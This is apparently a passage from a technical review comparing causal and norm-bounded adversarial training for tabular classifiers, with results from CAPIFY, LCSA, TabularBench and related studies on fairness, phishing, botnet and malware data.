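In the linear model from the theory of where to intervene, y = x₁ + u_y and x₂ = x₃ + y + u₂, with every noise variance equal to 1. Suppose an attacker leaves y unchanged but can shift the child x₂ and the co-parent x₃ by a total length of 0.5, in whichever direction increases the error on a record. A norm-bounded attacker changes the two values separately, but when a causal attacker raises x₃, x₂ rises too.

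If the predictor's error on a record is r, an attack increases its size from |r| to |r| + 0.5s, where s is √(w₂² + w₃²) for the norm-bounded attack and √(w₂² + (w₂ + w₃)²) for the causal attack. The table gives the resulting mean squared errors for the best predictor under each kind of training, and for a predictor that uses only the parent.

| Training | Weights | No attack | Norm-bounded attack | Causal attack |
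|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.50, 0.50, −0.50 | 0.50 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Norm-bounded | 0.73, 0.27, −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Causal | 0.66, 0.34, −0.34 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Parent only | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the ordinary predictor, the weight on the co-parent cancels the co-parent's effect on the child. Norm-bounded training shrinks this weight, so raising x₃ by 1 and updating x₂ moves the prediction by 0.14 instead of leaving it unchanged. At this budget, norm-bounded training therefore gives almost no protection against the causal attack. Causal training keeps the two weights equal and opposite and loses less accuracy on unaltered data, but it protects less well against an attacker who ignores the causal model.

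The comparison would be less favourable to causal training if the attacker could also shift the parent x₁. A causal attack on x₁ also changes y, and the ordinary predictor's output correctly changes with it. Because the training formula keeps the old label, training penalises this correct response and makes the predictor resist a real change in the outcome. Norm-bounded training also keeps the old label, but perturbations in a causal set move a cause together with its effects, as real changes do.

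### CAPIFY

Because the inner maximisation is hard to solve, Ehyaei and colleagues also derived an upper bound on it and turned the bound into a training method called CAPIFY. It adds three penalties to the ordinary loss:

μ₁ · (loss on the worst twin) + μ₂ · γ + μ₃ · ‖gradient of the loss‖

A twin is the record that the same person would have had with, say, a different gender. γ measures how far the loss departs from a linear approximation near the original record. The gradient passes through the structural equations, so it includes the effects of changing one feature on the others.

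They set all three coefficients to 1, but the bound multiplies the gradient by the radius of the causal set. If they trained with the radius of 0.05 that they used in testing, the gradient penalty was 20 times as strong as in the bound, so CAPIFY isn't simply a version of causal adversarial learning that takes less compute.

Classifiers were trained with 100 random seeds on each of six datasets. Adult contains census records, COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, Loan is a simulation with seven features, and the other three are small synthetic models. For each method, the table gives accuracy, the share of people treated inconsistently, and the share whose decision is fragile. A person is treated inconsistently if some record in their causal set, which includes the neighbourhoods of their twins, gets a different decision. The fragile share uses the same test but leaves out the twins.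 LLR is much like CAPIFY but doesn't use a causal model.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Norm-bounded | Causal | CAPIFY | LLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.80 / 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.22 / 0.04 | 0.80 / 0.23 / 0.05 | 0.78 / 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.76 / 0.23 / 0.04 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 / 0.21 / 0.04 | 0.68 / 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.67 / 0.14 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.62 / 0.35 / 0.04 |
| Loan | 0.85 / 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.81 / 0.27 / 0.16 | 0.67 / 0.26 / 0.19 | 0.70 / 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.69 / 0.27 / 0.12 |
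| Linear | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.59 / 0.90 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.90 / 0.26 | 0.62 / 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.64 / 0.31 / 0.27 |
| Non-linear | 0.71 / 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.57 / 0.55 / 0.37 | 0.34 / 0.48 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.38 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.41 / 0.20 |
| Independent | 0.72 / 0.05 / 0.04 | 0.63 / 0.30 / 0.11 | 0.59 / 0.35 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.69 / 0.22 / 0.08 |

On the Adult dataset, CAPIFY reduced inconsistent treatment from 0.21 to 0.07, while accuracy fell by two points. The improvement came from treating men and women alike. The share of people who received a different decision from their counterfactual twin of the other sex fell from 0.18 to 0.03, while the share whose decision could be changed by a small perturbation rose slightly.

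Accuracy fell much more on Loan, from 0.85 to 0.70. In that simulation, gender affects income and loan size, which affect repayment, so a classifier that treats twins alike has to give up useful information. CAPIFY reduced the fragile share from 0.23 to 0.14, but norm-bounded training reduced it to 0.16 and lost only four points of accuracy. CAPIFY has a clear advantage in fairness between twins, but its fragile share was smaller than LLR's on two datasets, larger on three and the same on COMPAS.

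Direct causal training reached an accuracy of 0.34 on the non-linear data, and CAPIFY reached 0.45. A classifier that always answered 1 would do better than both. It would be right at least half the time, because the printed formula for the labels makes every record at least as likely to be in class 1 as in class 0. It would also be perfectly consistent.

Poor optimisation probably explains much of this. In the "independent" dataset, the sensitive attribute affects nothing, yet switching it changed the decision for 28% of people after norm-bounded training and 34% after causal training, compared with 2% after ordinary training. In the linear dataset, twins always differ by 1 in X₁ + X₂, so a classifier based on X₁ + X₂ − S would treat every pair alike. A rough calculation from the equations gives it an accuracy of about 0.69. CAPIFY reached 0.62 and still treated 15% of people differently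 from their twins. Ehyaei and colleagues trained for only ten epochs, and they attribute causal training's low accuracy to known problems with adversarial training.

### Training on LCSA's examples

Zhou and colleagues took all five kinds of network from their main experiment, trained them on LCSA's examples, and attacked them again. The table shows accuracy before and after this training for two cases with quite different results.

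| Attack | TabTransformer, URL | TabNet, CTU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% → 91.5% | 96.1% → 95.6% |
| LCSA | 2.1% → 88.9% | 10.6% → 94.7% |
| PGD | 34.7% → 89.3% | 95.9% → 94.5% |
| Adv-VAE | 28.4% → 88.1% | 95.7% → 93.2% |
| CAPGD | 11.3% → 86.7% | 96.0% → 91.8% |
| CaFA | 17.2% → 85.4% | 95.8% → 85.6% |
| MOEVA | 54.1% → 84.2% | 26.1% → 88.7% |

On the phishing data, the training restored most of the lost accuracy, even under attacks that were not used in training. On the botnet data, it also protected TabNet against LCSA and MOEVA, but made it more vulnerable to CaFA. CaFA had almost no effect on the original network but lowered the trained network's accuracy by ten points.

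MOEVA, which needs no gradients, was the weakest attack in the table on all five phishing networks before training and the strongest on all five afterwards. This is a common warning sign that training has masked the gradients without removing the underlying weakness. Masking can't account for all of the improvement, because MOEVA's success also fell on most of the networks. But STG's accuracy under MOEVA went from 84.7% to 83.8%, so training didn't improve that network's robustness to MOEVA.

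Zhou and colleagues conclude that standard geometric defences are inadequate for this kind of data, but they didn't train any network on PGD examples for comparison. Simonetto and colleagues had trained networks this way on four of the same datasets and tested them with CAA, their combination of CAPGD and MOEVA. On URL, PGD training raised TabTransformer's accuracy under attack from 8.9% to 56.7%. On the loan data, it raised TabTransformer's accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3%, but VIME's only from 2.4% to 10.4%.

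The difference between 84.2% and 56.7% doesn't measure the benefit of causal training, because the attacks differed in strength. MOEVA reduced the accuracy of a TabTransformer without such training to 18.2% in Simonetto and colleagues' test and to 54.1% in Zhou and colleagues' test.

Some of the PGD-trained networks also failed in ways that these accuracies can hide, because the accuracies cover only the class that an attacker wants to disguise. After PGD training, TabNet's accuracy on unaltered records rose from about 80% to 98.4% on the intensive care data and fell to zero on the loans, probably because it had learned to give nearly every record the same label. A network that labels everything as phishing would have perfect robust accuracy by this measure, so a fair comparison also needs the false alarm rate.

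### Do training examples have to be realistic?

Realistic examples take longer to make, so security researchers had already asked whether training on unrealistic ones would be enough. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) trained text classifiers, botnet detectors and malware detectors on both kinds. For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words and the realistic one replaced them with synonyms. For botnets, they compared PGD with FENCE, which recalculates dependent features. For malware, they compared PGD with AIMED, which edits actual program files and checks that they still run. The table gives accuracy under the realistic attack in one test from each domain.

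| Task | Ordinary training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Botnets (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

The botnet result is the most relevant because FENCE works much like propagation. None of PGD's examples satisfied the rules of the data, but training on them protected the detector completely against FENCE's examples. Both attacks relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443.

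For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also trained on examples from MOEVA, all of which satisfied the listed rules, but accuracy under AIMED fell slightly, to 75.8%. Making four times as many examples that took little compute to generate had no noticeable effect. They attribute the different outcomes to the direction and size of the changes. In the botnet tests, the two attacks moved records in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.88 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity in the malware test was only 0.39.

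In the malware test, the size of the changes may matter more than their realism. AIMED moved records about 2,000 times as far as PGD did, by the paper's measure. The PGD examples were also made on a neural network and then used to train a random forest, which may have different weaknesses. The test therefore doesn't show that large but inconsistent changes would have failed.

More recent results also suggest that training data needn't be consistent to be useful. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) evaluated more than 200 models, many of them trained with extra synthetic records. Some of these records came from GOGGLE, a generator that learns a graph of dependencies between features. Others came from Cutmix, which randomly mixes half the features of two records of the same class. Mixing two loan applications this way would often produce a wrong debt-to-income ratio. Yet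 Cutmix came first in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, and no method was consistently best.

Most image defences with "causal" in their name address a different question. Zhang and colleagues still train on norm-bounded examples. *Demystifying Causal Features on Adversarial Examples and Causal Inoculation for Robust Network* (Kim, Lee and Ro, 2023) estimates which internal features of an adversarially trained network support the right answer and adds them to other defences.

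### Using only the causes

A defender could also remove every feature except the target's parents, as Cai and colleagues' theory suggests. But in the linear model, both kinds of adversarial training do better than this at an attack budget of 0.5. They reduce the child's weight only as much as needed for the given budget, and drop the child altogether once the budget reaches about 1.25.

A parents-only model could be very costly for a lender. It would ignore missed payments, because they are an effect of financial distress. In the earlier example with 1,000 borrowers, it would give everyone the same 10% chance of distress.

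A parents-only model is also unsafe if its inputs are false. An applicant who overstates their salary changes the number on the form without changing their ability to repay. Reported income is an effect of actual income, and the classifier receives the reported figure. Removing the target's effects from the inputs therefore doesn't protect against lies about its causes. Neither Cai and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested a parents-only model under attack.

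### The missing comparison

Ehyaei and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, since they trained the same classifiers on norm-bounded and causal sets for the same number of epochs. Causal training gave a smaller fragile share only on the non-linear data, where the classifier's accuracy collapsed. But training seems to have gone badly for both methods, and equal epochs don't mean equal computing time. Each LCSA step runs a record through ten causal models as well as the classifier, and FENCE took about eight times as long as PGD to make an example. Given as much computing time as causal training, PGD training could use more steps or restarts.

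A better experiment would train copies of one network on PGD examples, on full LCSA examples and on LCSA examples without propagation, with equal computing time and separately tuned step sizes. Comparing the two LCSA versions would show whether any benefit came from the causal model or just from a stronger attack. The labels would also have to be correct, which requires either leaving the target's causes unchanged or recomputing the outcome after changing them.

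The attackers in this experiment would have to know about the defence and adapt to it. Simonetto and colleagues restrict their benchmark to adversarial training because other defences have failed against such attackers. An attacker facing a network trained on LCSA's examples could learn a different causal graph or make changes that the original graph would discourage. CaFA's success against the trained TabNet suggests that this might work. The tests should also include larger budgets than the one used in training. On the phishing data, raising the budget from 0.5 to 5 reduced the accuracy of TabNet with adversarial training alone to zero, while the best version that also used synthetic data stayed above 40%.
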